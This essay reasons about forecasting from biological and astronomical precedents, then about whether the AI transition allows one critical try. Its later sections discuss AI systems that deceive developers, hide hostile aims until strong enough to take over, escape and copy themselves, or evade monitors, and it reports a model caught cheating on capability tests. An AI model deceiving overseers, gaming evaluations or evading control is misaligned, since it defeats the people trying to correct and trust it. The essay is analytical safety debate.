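The Titius–Bode law gives a planet's distance from the sun as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^m astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the earth to the sun and m is 0 for Venus, 1 for the earth, 2 for Mars and so on. The formula fitted the known planets beyond Mercury if astronomers left a gap at m = 3. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2 AU, where the formula gave 19.6, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found the dwarf planet Ceres in the gap. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune at 30 AU, where the formula gave 38.8. The formula had matched two newly discovered bodies before it failed, but nobody had a physical reason for it.

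Twentieth-century theorists had a physical reason for expecting giant planets to orbit far from their stars. They held that planets form in a disc of gas and dust around a young star, and that a giant needs a solid core of roughly ten times the earth's mass before it can pull in enough gas. Close to the star there is too little solid material for such a core, because ice survives only beyond about 3 AU. Jupiter, which orbits the sun every 12 years at 5.2 AU, fitted this account well.

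In November 1995, Mayor and Queloz, in *A Jupiter-mass companion to a solar-type star*, reported a giant planet around the star 51 Pegasi. They had not seen the planet itself. According to the announcement, *51 Pegasi*, they had measured the star moving back and forth at 59 metres per second every 4.23 days, as it would if a planet of at least 0.47 times Jupiter's mass were pulling on it. For a star like the sun, Kepler's third law gives the size of the orbit:

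a<sup>3</sup> = P<sup>2</sup>

where a is the distance in AU and P is the period in years. A period of 4.23 days is 0.0116 years, so the planet is only about 0.05 AU from its star, well inside the distance of Mercury from the sun. Scientific American's *20 Years Later* puts the temperature of its cloud tops at about 1,000°C.

The signal was so strange that Mayor and Queloz waited for another observing season before writing it up. Discover's *From 0 to 5,000 Planets in Exactly 20 Years* reports that one of the journal's reviewers then rejected the paper. Yet physics had never ruled out such a planet. In 1952 the astronomer Otto Struve pointed out that a planet like Jupiter might orbit very close to its star, and suggested looking for one. In 1980 Peter Goldreich and Scott Tremaine calculated that a disc could substantially change the orbit of a young giant planet. Mayor and Queloz suggested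 that their planet might have formed farther out and moved inwards.

Later surveys showed that the 51 Pegasi system was not typical either. Only about one sunlike star in a hundred has a giant planet that close. Between a third and a half have a planet between Earth and Neptune in size that orbits within roughly Mercury's distance from the Sun, and the solar system has no planet of that size. Many distant giants have long, narrow orbits, unlike the nearly circular ones of Jupiter and Saturn.

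The early discoveries were misleading because astronomers found the most easily detected planets first. Jupiter makes the sun move at only about 12 metres per second, over a 12-year cycle, so detecting it from another star would take better instruments and much longer observation than Mayor and Queloz needed. A forecaster who switched from the solar system to the new planets as a model in 1996 would have replaced one unrepresentative sample with another.

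The law of gravitation held in other planetary systems, and astronomers relied on it to find them. The idea that planets form in discs also held up. Immanuel Kant and Pierre-Simon Laplace had developed versions of it from the solar system alone, where the planets all orbit in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Astronomers have since photographed discs around many young stars, and in 2018 they photographed a giant planet still growing in the disc around the star PDS 70.

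### Replaying the tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life* that evolution depends heavily on chance events. He imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and replaying it a million times. "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again," he wrote. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that Gould described two different experiments, one in which the replay starts from exactly the same conditions and one in which somebody first makes a tiny change.

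Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, replied that evolution keeps producing the same solutions. Image-forming eyes may have evolved about 40 times, and sabre teeth evolved separately in several groups of mammals. He concluded that many evolutionary routes lead to a limited number of outcomes.

Lists of this kind cannot settle the argument, because nobody knows how many species faced the same conditions and evolved something else. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes (a kind of lemur) both extract grubs from wood, but woodpeckers use a beak and a long tongue while aye-ayes use their teeth and a long finger. Elephants, chameleons and octopuses have no close counterparts. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and other animals there did not evolve into close copies of the missing mammals.

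Richard Lenski began a more direct test in 1988. He founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell and gave each the same low-glucose broth. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold over six or seven generations. They freeze a sample every 500 generations and can revive it later.

All 12 populations evolved faster growth and larger cells. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that after 50,000 generations a typical population was about 70% fitter than its ancestor, while two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few per cent. The populations often had mutations in the same genes, but rarely the same mutations. Half also evolved much higher mutation rates.

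The broth had always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one of the populations began to grow on it, and that population increased several-fold. None of the other populations had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations.

The ability might have come from a single very rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008, *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*) tested this by reviving bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and letting them evolve again, thousands of times in all. If one rare mutation was enough, the starting point should have made no difference.

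Only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again. No such mutants appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, which implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about one cell in 2.8 trillion would have produced one. None appeared among another 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations either. So at least one earlier mutation had made the later step more likely.

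Researchers later worked out some of the history. Growing on citrate would have been slightly useful to the ancestor, but bacteria that were quickly getting better at using glucose would have outcompeted any mutant that could grow this way. These improvements then made the ability to use citrate harmful. Further mutations, some of which probably helped the bacteria use acetate (a waste product of glucose), made it slightly useful again.

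How rare the ability is depends on the conditions. Other researchers have obtained it by selecting for it directly, although Blount and colleagues say this took prolonged and intense selection. Minnich and Hovde, who have challenged Lenski's interpretation, agree in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) that no second case has appeared in his flasks.

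Researchers also tested whether different histories can lead to the same result. They took bacteria from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and gave them a different sugar, maltose. At first some grew much better than others, but after another 1,000 generations most of the difference had gone.

Gould was therefore right that an outcome can depend on an accident thousands of generations earlier, but selection often overcomes such accidents, as Conway Morris argued. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies and found that closely related populations usually adapt in similar ways, but that different outcomes become more likely as their histories diverge. Lenski's experiment began with 12 copies of one cell, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if life started again from nothing.

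### Innovations that seem to have happened once

*Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (Vermeij, 2006) tested the natural inference that something that has evolved only once in four billion years was very unlikely. It compared 23 innovations that biologists thought unique with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. The 23 include the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*. The supposedly unique innovations were significantly more likely to be over 540 million years old.

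Vermeij's explanation was that evidence disappears over time. He looked at groups that had separately evolved the same fairly recent innovation, such as a tooth on the shell that some marine snails use in hunting. Of the groups with a fossil record, 50% to 75% contained five species or fewer. Groups this small can easily die out, and a biologist looking much later would find only the large group that survived.

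*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes an event that biologists long thought had happened only once. More than a billion years ago, a complex cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium and gradually turned it into part of itself. Over half a million species of land plants descend from that cell. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

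An innovation might also be unique because the first species to acquire it occupied the available niches. Bacteria evolved the ability to live on light in two quite different ways, and *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that these two groups then left no niche for a third. A successful species may also have destroyed the conditions in which it arose. For example, photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, which would probably prevent life from starting again on Earth today.

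An innovation that appears once in the record may have been improbable, may have prevented its own repetition, or may have happened several times without leaving evidence. In Lenski's experiment, the bacteria live in separate flasks, so those that grow on citrate in one flask cannot stop those in another from evolving the same ability. Competition therefore does not explain why only one population acquired it. Populations in nature are seldom isolated in this way, so a single occurrence is a poor measure of how difficult an innovation is to evolve.

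### Why life's early start is weak evidence

Life appeared on Earth soon after the planet became habitable, and many scientists have concluded from this that life starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, showed that life's early start is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears. Intelligent observers took billions of years to evolve. If they always take that long, they can only evolve on planets where life began early, whether or not life usually begins early.

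Suppose that life has the same small chance of starting in each moment, at a rate λ. The chance that it has started within a time t is then 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>. Suppose also that it had to start within a longer time T for observers to exist by now. Since we do exist, what matters is the chance that life began within t, given that it began within T:

(1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>)

If λ is very large, life starts almost at once and this chance is close to 1. If λ is very small, life almost certainly started only once, at a moment that could equally well have fallen anywhere in the period T, so the chance is t/T. For any other rate, the chance is between these values. An early start therefore cannot favour a fast process over a slow one by a likelihood ratio of more than

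1 / (t/T) = T/t

Spiegel and Turner calculated this limit under several assumptions. The times in the table are in billions of years, counted from when they assumed the earth became habitable.

| Assumptions | Life began within (t) | Life had to begin within (T) | Greatest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Optimistic | 0.20 | 3.00 | 15 |
| Purely hypothetical | 0.01 | 3.00 | 300 |

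In one version of the conservative case, observers need at least 3.1 billion years to evolve, so life had only 0.9 billion years to start. Its appearance after 0.8 billion years tells us almost nothing about how readily life starts. This timing is stronger evidence in the optimistic case, but the conclusion still depends on the prior probability. Multiplying the odds by 15 raises a probability of 50% to 94%, but raises a probability of 1 in 10,000 to only 0.15%. Chemists do not know enough about how life began to choose between those prior probabilities.

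Spiegel and Turner thought a single case of life with a separate origin would be much stronger evidence. Our existence does not depend on whether anything ever lived on Mars, so the selection effect would not apply to a discovery of life there.

### Kipping's odds

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long observers take to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated this time as unknown too, and found that assuming intelligence evolves very slowly is least favourable to the idea that life starts quickly.

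Let H be the total time for which the earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years. If life and intelligence are both slow to appear, every pair of waiting times that adds up to no more than H is equally likely. On a graph with one waiting time on each axis, these pairs fill a triangle of area H<sup>2</sup>/2. We know only that life began in the first t years, so the time intelligence then took is also uncertain by t years. The pairs that match what we know therefore fill a square of area t<sup>2</sup> and have a probability of 2t<sup>2</sup>/H<sup>2</sup>.

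If life instead starts almost at once, only the wait for intelligence varies. It can fall anywhere between 0 and H, so the probability of a match is t/H. Dividing this by the first probability gives the minimum odds in favour of a fast start:

H / (2t)

This is half of what we would get by comparing t with the whole habitable period, because intelligence also needs time to evolve, and that requirement makes an early start about twice as likely even when life is slow to begin.

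The result depends heavily on the date of the earliest evidence for life. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) updated the odds after biologists estimated that the last common ancestor of everything now alive lived 4.2 billion years ago.

| Earliest evidence of life | Billions of years ago | t (billions of years) | Minimum odds |
|---|---|---|---|
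| Microfossils in Australia | 3.465 | 0.939 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Fossil microbial mats in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in a zircon crystal (disputed) | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 to 1 |

Statisticians conventionally call evidence strong when the odds exceed 10 to 1, so Kipping concluded that there was now strong evidence for a fast start. He showed that this holds for any plausible estimate of how long the earth will remain habitable. But it is sensitive to the new date, whose 95% interval extends to 4.09 billion years ago. Using that date would reduce the odds to 8.4 to 1. Kipping acknowledges that the new date may prove wrong, and that life could still be rare if few planets resemble the early earth.

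His 2020 paper found no comparable evidence about intelligence. It gave odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligent observers would rarely evolve again if the earth's history restarted.

### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence is improbable. His evidence was that humans appeared late, about halfway through the sun's life. He saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star lasts. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect our sun to be young. If it usually took far longer, the few observers who evolved in time would mostly appear after much of their star's life had passed, as we did. He concluded that our evolution included one or two "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the sun's life.

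Later authors proposed more steps. When n hard steps all happen within a habitable period H, the average wait for each one, and the average time left after the last, is

H / (n + 1)

Mills and colleagues consider five popular candidates for the steps: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. With H at 5.3 billion years, the formula gives an average gap of 0.88 billion years. The actual gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the Earth has perhaps 0.9 billion habitable years left. The fit is impressive, but people chose the five steps after they knew the dates.

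The formula does not include the difficulty of any step. One hard step might usually take 50 billion years and another 50 trillion, but observers would find that both had taken about 0.9 billion on average, because observers exist only where both happened in time. So we cannot tell from the dates in a successful history which hard step was harder.

Mills and colleagues dispute Carter's starting assumption that nothing would have delayed human evolution if its steps were easy. They propose that none of the steps was especially improbable. Complex cells and animals had to wait billions of years for suitable conditions to develop on the earth's surface, and humans appeared fairly soon after the planet could support them. Each step could seem to have happened only once because evidence of other instances was lost or because the first arrivals outcompeted later ones. Mills and colleagues do not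 claim to have refuted Carter. Some fossils over 540 million years old may come from complex cells that arose separately from our ancestors, and proof of this would be strong evidence that the step to complex cells was not hard.

### Surviving past technologies

The same selection effect weakens the argument that humanity will probably survive the next dangerous technology because it has survived every previous one. Freitas-Groff counted nine kinds of threatening invention. If we ignore the selection effect, surviving all nine favours, by about 99 to 1, the theory that they were harmless over the theory that each carried a 40% risk of extinction.

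The selection effect removes this advantage. Life's early start provided some information because observers could have existed if life had started at any time up to T. But only survivors can look back on past technologies. If we condition on the existence of observers, as Spiegel and Turner did, the record of survival has a probability of 1 under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

This may go too far. The philosopher John Leslie imagined fifty marksmen shooting at a prisoner and all missing. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, yet he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. He was alive before they fired, so he could have worked out then how unlikely he was to survive if they were trying to hit him. People who remember the world before nuclear weapons are in much the same position. It is less clear what people born later should conclude, since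 they would never have been born if a nuclear war had killed everyone first.

We can avoid much of this dispute by using evidence from events that could have gone differently and still left people alive to record them. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Historians can count such incidents, and accidents that killed thousands without threatening everyone. A smaller bias remains, because a world with many close calls is less likely to have lasted until historians could count them.

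### Which generalisations survived

Astronomers were right about gravitation and about planets forming in discs, but wrong about where giant planets would be. The Titius–Bode formula, which also failed, was only a pattern, but the argument that giants need ice was a good explanation of how they form. Astronomers went wrong when they inferred from it where giants would end up, which also depends on how they move after forming. A claim about one process can hold in a new system where other processes are at work, but a claim about the final arrangement is reliable only if it accounts for every process that matters.

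In Lenski's experiment, broad descriptions of one population were more likely to be true of the others than detailed ones were. Fitness rose in all 12 populations, and mutations often affected the same genes, but the particular mutations differed and only one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate. Claims about how often life or intelligence arises have not yet been tested in a comparable way.

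For transformative AI, this favours a claim such as "AI that can do research will speed up research", which could be true in many different transitions. Earlier transitions such as industrialisation provide much weaker support for claims about how many years the transition will take or which industries will change first, because these also depend on spending, regulation and other factors.

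## Whether the transition is one trial or many

The dispute over whether the transition to transformative AI is one trial or many is mostly about how much practice with earlier models helps. Nobody could repeat the transition if it killed everyone, whereas the biologist Richard Lenski could thaw bacteria from an earlier generation and let them evolve again. But companies release new models every few months and learn from their faults, so people get a lot of practice before the stakes become that high.

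### The argument for one critical try

According to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, the critical try comes when people first run an AI powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. They can learn many things from weaker systems before then, but they cannot learn from a failure on that try, and he thinks most of the danger comes from this. If people could go back four years each time an AI destroyed the world, he would expect them to find out within a century which safety methods work.

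His reasoning has four steps:

1. Developers cannot make an AI safe by letting it attempt a catastrophe and correcting it afterwards.
2. They must therefore develop and test their methods on systems too weak to cause one.
3. A stronger system has options that weaker systems lacked, such as deceiving its developers successfully.
4. The methods must therefore work in conditions where nobody has tested them.

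Developers will usually catch a weak system that tries to deceive them, and can train it to stop. A more capable system might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Yudkowsky reasons that if deception appears about midway through the sequence of problems, around half the problems of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will first appear after it. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately and find solutions that still worked on stronger systems.

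A careful developer could not avoid the problem by building only weak systems, because others would build stronger ones. Yudkowsky expected that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five more groups would be able to as well.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty in aligning superintelligence. They compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each higher rung brings a larger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see which rung that is.

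### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses three historical cases to explain what he means by having only one try.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the antenna-pointing code, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. A plan for fixing mistakes helps only while the means of fixing them still works. A company that relies on retraining faulty models would be in the same position if one of them could prevent the retraining.

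NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers knew the physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but they could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on earth. Of the three cases, this is the closest to the step from weak AI to strong AI, because the fault arose from a difference between the tests and the real flight. The loss was not critical for humanity, though, and NASA later sent other spacecraft to Mars.

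France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. In May 1940 the German army attacked through the Ardennes forest instead, where French commanders had expected the terrain to delay it for at least three days and probably a week. France fell before it could use what it had learned. It could survive losing some of the war's many battles, but it could not refight the war with better forts after losing it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a founder, who can redesign a shoe many times but usually gets one chance to make the company succeed.

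A reader familiar with military history objected that the Maginot Line had done its job of pushing the German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it. France lost because that army lost the battle. This means a different part of the plan failed, but France still could not fight the campaign again.

Yudkowsky thinks the Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without earlier experience, but that people still had not learned enough. He claims that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft. Higher stakes may also change the behaviour the developers are trying to predict. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether to trust them with a billion, because a thief can see that ten dollars is not worth stealing.

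The three cases show that careful people can fail at a task they can try only once, but not how often this happens, since Yudkowsky picked them because they went wrong. A former aerospace engineer commenting on the essay offered something closer to a base rate. About half of the CubeSats (very small, cheap satellites) launched up to around 2009 never made contact or failed within days. That later fell to about 20%, partly because new builders could buy parts that had already worked in space. Experience from earlier launches therefore helped people on their first attempt, but it came from many failed satellites, and nobody could collect such failures from AI systems able to kill everyone.

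### Why one side still wins a war

Another reader pointed out that Germany, too, had only one try at the 1940 campaign, and it won. Each side in a war needs only to make fewer serious mistakes than the other, so a side with one try can still have a 50% chance of success. To conclude that failure is likely, we also need to know how hard the task is and how much it differs from anything people have practised.

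This is a good objection to anyone who infers doom from the lack of a second chance. Having one try does matter in a contest, because the better side is less likely to win a single game than a series. A team that wins 60% of its games will win a best-of-five series about 68% of the time.

Even if humanity has only one try, an AI trying to take over might have more. People could fail to notice the first attempt, or stop one AI and then build another that tries again. If each of ten independent attempts had a 10% chance of success, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. People would do better if they learned from each failed attempt and made the next one harder. Humanity could also lose without the AI winning, for example if an engineered disease killed everyone and the AI then broke down for lack of maintenance.

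### What people can learn beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that people must succeed on the first critical try. But he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. Christiano argued that researchers could already test methods on small-scale models of alignment failures and against standards, not yet met, for understanding how AI systems work internally.

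He also thought researchers could study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, deception alone will be fatal, so the other problems it hides make no difference. Solving it would let them see those problems and work on them. The argument is sound if a solution found on weaker systems also works on stronger ones, which Yudkowsky doubts.

Christiano also argued that an AI is unlikely to conceal its abilities until it can build something as advanced as molecular machines. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and training would select against one that held back. So people should first see systems that can do something slightly less impressive than that. This is a reason to expect warning of dangerous abilities, but not necessarily of dangerous goals, which an AI could hide while showing everything it can do.

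Christiano conceded that companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment. A bridge builder soon has to change methods that fail, but an AI company may keep making money with a method that will not work on later systems. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions but not for scientists.

Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) argues that a critical try is not necessarily frightening. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could contain a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People also landed on the moon on the first try, after practising in situations similar enough to the landing to make them fairly confident. Carlsmith thinks the main worry about AI is that nobody may be able to find safe situations similar enough to the dangerous one, which is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

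Replies to the 2026 essay centred on the same disagreement. Readers had brought Sam Marks's earlier criticism of Yudkowsky into the discussion, and Marks accepted that there will be critical tries but held that work on weaker AIs can greatly change the odds. How much it helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time and how similar the later systems are. Yudkowsky and his critics therefore agree that something transfers from weak systems to strong ones, but disagree about how much. *Irretrievability* explains why too little might transfer, but its historical cases cannot be used to measure how much does.

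### Whether a critical try is avoidable

Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. He places it at the first point where AIs gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four ways this could come about:

| Who has the advantage | What disaster would require | Prospects of preventing the advantage |
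|---|---|---|
| One AI | That AI tries to take over | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| A group able to coordinate | All of them try together | Harder, since people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| A group acting separately within a short time | Many seek power at nearly the same time | Harder still, since cutting off communication would not be enough |
| A group acting separately over a long time | Many seek power before people can recover | Easier than the short-term case, since people have time to respond |

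Suppose one AI escapes from a company and starts copying itself, and another does the same in a different country without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins. If they are two days apart, the same failures could be much more dangerous. Whether a failure is critical therefore depends partly on how fast people can respond.

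Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished "first" from "critical" in a comment on the 2026 essay. A try is more of a "first" the more it differs from earlier tries, and it is "critical" if its failure would be unacceptable. People can make it less of a first by running tests that closely resemble the real situation, and less critical by adding monitoring and backups. He thinks realistic tests are unusually hard to design for AI, because an AI may recognise that it is being tested. He compares this to a spacecraft whose software behaves differently when it detects that no astronauts are on board.

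### Why smooth progress does not settle it

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects the book's division of AI development into before and after. AI abilities have grown continuously, though exponentially, and different skills pass the human level at different times, so he expects no single moment when AI becomes superhuman. He also expects people to have better AI for defence and safety research. He concludes that they will have more than one chance to get the transition right, and that accidents will grow in size well before anything could kill everyone.

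A reply in the comments was that even if the move from "before" to "after" is continuous, methods still have to work on both sides. A river may rise by a steady centimetre an hour towards the top of a flood wall, but until it gets there, the streets behind the wall stay dry and nobody can tell from them whether the town's pumps can cope with a flood.

Barak answered that the transition would consist of many trials. He imagines a sequence of models, M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub> and so on, each slightly more capable and slightly more widely used than the last. Developers would have to extend their methods only from the first n models to the next one, not from today's chatbot directly to a system that could take over the world. The dangers would stay hidden only if each model concealed its aims perfectly while still failing at many other tasks, which he finds very unlikely. He thinks humanity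 is more likely to get many chances and fail at all of them than to get only one and fail.

This is a strong reply if models improve gradually at hiding their aims and some fail at it. Another commenter described how things could still go wrong, even if capability rises smoothly throughout. Suppose AIs above some level of capability, X, can reliably hide hostile aims, but cannot take over until they reach a much higher level, Y. If the models between X and Y share an interest in waiting, researchers can study only the ones below X, and their methods have to work all the way up to Y.

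Barak and his critics could settle part of this by measuring how well models hide things and how well researchers detect it. If detection improves faster, X moves up towards Y, so the untested range shrinks. A graph of general capability, however smooth, does not show which is improving faster. Barak also accepts that his argument depends on future systems being scaled-up versions of current ones. If superintelligence needs a completely different approach, he would expect it to take longer and would worry less about the current approach.

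### Extending trust one system at a time

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) turns the idea of small steps into a plan. Developers would start with an AI they could trust with research projects that take a human expert 12 months. They would ask it to build a system they could trust with 24-month projects, then use that system to build the next, so that no system would have to align one vastly more capable than itself.

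A 12-month system could check a 24-month system in two ways. Many copies of the 12-month system could divide up the work of grading a long project. They could also test the 24-month system on questions whose answers they have but it does not, such as forecasts about past events. The amount of checking would grow with the capability being checked, so the plan does more than split one large increase in capability into smaller steps.

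The plan also relies on a great deal of AI labour. Ten thousand AI researchers working at ten times human speed would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year. The essay accepts that some research has to happen in sequence, so this would not produce 100,000 years of progress.

Critics replied that the plan's first step assumes alignment is already solved. If developers cannot tell whether the first system's safety research is honest, they cannot tell whether its successor is safe either. One commenter recalled a simulated robot hand that learned to look as though it was holding a ball, because the people grading it could not see the difference. An AI rewarded for safety research that people find convincing could similarly learn to produce research that only looks sound. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that any AI able to solve alignment would already be too capable to trust.

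The essay's answer is that the first system needs to follow instructions only on projects like those it trained on, and would not have to be safe with unlimited power. This is a much lower requirement, but training a successor is an unusual research project, because a small fault in the result may carry over into every later system. The plan is plausible if each system catches more faults than it introduces, but nobody has yet shown that they would.

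### The arithmetic of a series of steps

If each step to a stronger system preserves safety with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of getting through k steps safely is p<sup>k</sup>.

| Safety of each step (p) | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

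Developers who want a 90% chance of getting through 20 steps need each step to be about 99.5% safe. In Kokotajlo's example, two independent critical tries, each with a one-third chance of failure, leave a 44% chance of surviving both.

Smaller steps should each have a higher p, so the table does not imply that taking more of them is worse. Suppose a single leap from weak to strong AI has a 50% chance of being safe. Dividing it into ten steps that are each 93.3% safe gains nothing, because the overall chance is still 50%. If each step is 99.5% safe, the overall chance rises to 95%. Going gradually helps only if the risk of a step falls faster than its size.

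It might well do so, because people can correct errors between steps. If they detect and repair a failure with probability c before the next step, the chance that a step ends safely becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)

If each step has a 90% chance of success (p), all ten steps succeed 35% of the time without repair. If people repair half of all failures, this rises to 60%, and if they repair four fifths, it rises to 82%. Christiano and Barak are in effect arguing that the share of failures people repair (c) is high, at least until late in the process.

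By definition, nobody can repair the failure of a critical try. If the last two of the ten steps are critical, and people repair four fifths of the earlier failures, the overall chance of success falls from 82% to 69%. Even perfect repair in the first eight steps could not raise it above 81%, the chance that the last two both succeed. Once repair is perfect, only improving p on the critical steps helps, and earlier experience is useful only to the extent that it improves p on those steps.

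Failures may also share a cause. Suppose that developers use the same safety method at every step, and that it has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes it fail every time. Each step is still 90% safe, but the probability that all ten succeed is now 90%, instead of the 35% it would be if the steps were independent, because they succeed or fail together. The first step would also reveal the flaw, so people might have time to fix it. A flaw that had no effect until the critical try would be much worse, because the earlier successes would be no evidence against it.

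A shared cause of failure does more harm when people rely on backups. Three independent monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will all miss only one such action in a thousand. If all three are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss one in ten. This is a serious problem for any plan in which AIs check other AIs of the same kind.

### Failures in current models

Barak asked his critics what evidence from current AI systems would change their expectations. One replied that models should almost never lie in their written reasoning, delete all of a project's code, or fail a safety test they are able to pass. Developers say they will keep such problems under control, and this critic wanted them to show that they could before building stronger systems. A method that works well enough on today's models may not be good enough for later ones.

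OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to meet this standard in June 2026, when METR caught it trying to cheat in tests of its abilities. Researchers could study the cheating without anyone coming to harm, as Christiano, Carlsmith and Barak would expect of a failure before any critical try. But METR detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same basic set-up, so whatever developers had learned from earlier models had not prevented it.

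GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been trying to get a higher score, not waiting for a better opportunity to do harm. Catching it is therefore weak evidence that developers would catch a model that was waiting for such an opportunity.

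## How forecasts of AI have scored so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast of the transition to transformative AI, but many predictions about AI's test results, revenues and abilities can already be checked. This record may show whether base rates, trends or causal models work best for forecasting AI. It is relevant to the transition only if people who predict next year's results well are also better than others at predicting what happens later.

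### How to score a probability

A calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time, but calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. Suppose ten trains run one morning and five are late. Anna gave every train a 50% chance of being late. Ben gave five of them an 80% chance, and four of those were late. He gave the other five a 20% chance, and one was late. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help a passenger choose a train.

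The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)<sup>2</sup>

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Anna scores 0.25. Ben was 0.2 away from the truth on eight trains and 0.8 away on two, so he scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10, or 0.16. Forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating, because anyone who reports a probability she doesn't believe should expect a worse score.

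A single outcome can refute a forecast of 0% or 100%, but it can't show whether a probability in between was well calibrated. If someone gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and it does, her Brier score is a poor 0.81. But about one in ten of a calibrated forecaster's 10% predictions come true, and this may have been one of them.

A single outcome can favour one forecaster over another. If one forecaster gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by some date and another gave it 90%, its arrival by then would favour the second by 9 to 1. Forecasts are often much closer than that. Karnofsky gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and Davidson gave it 8%, so its arrival by then would favour Karnofsky by only 1.25 to 1.

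### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on a particular threat, such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events over short periods. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those answers.

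AI systems did much better than either group expected on three written tests, and in July 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to these results.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
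| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
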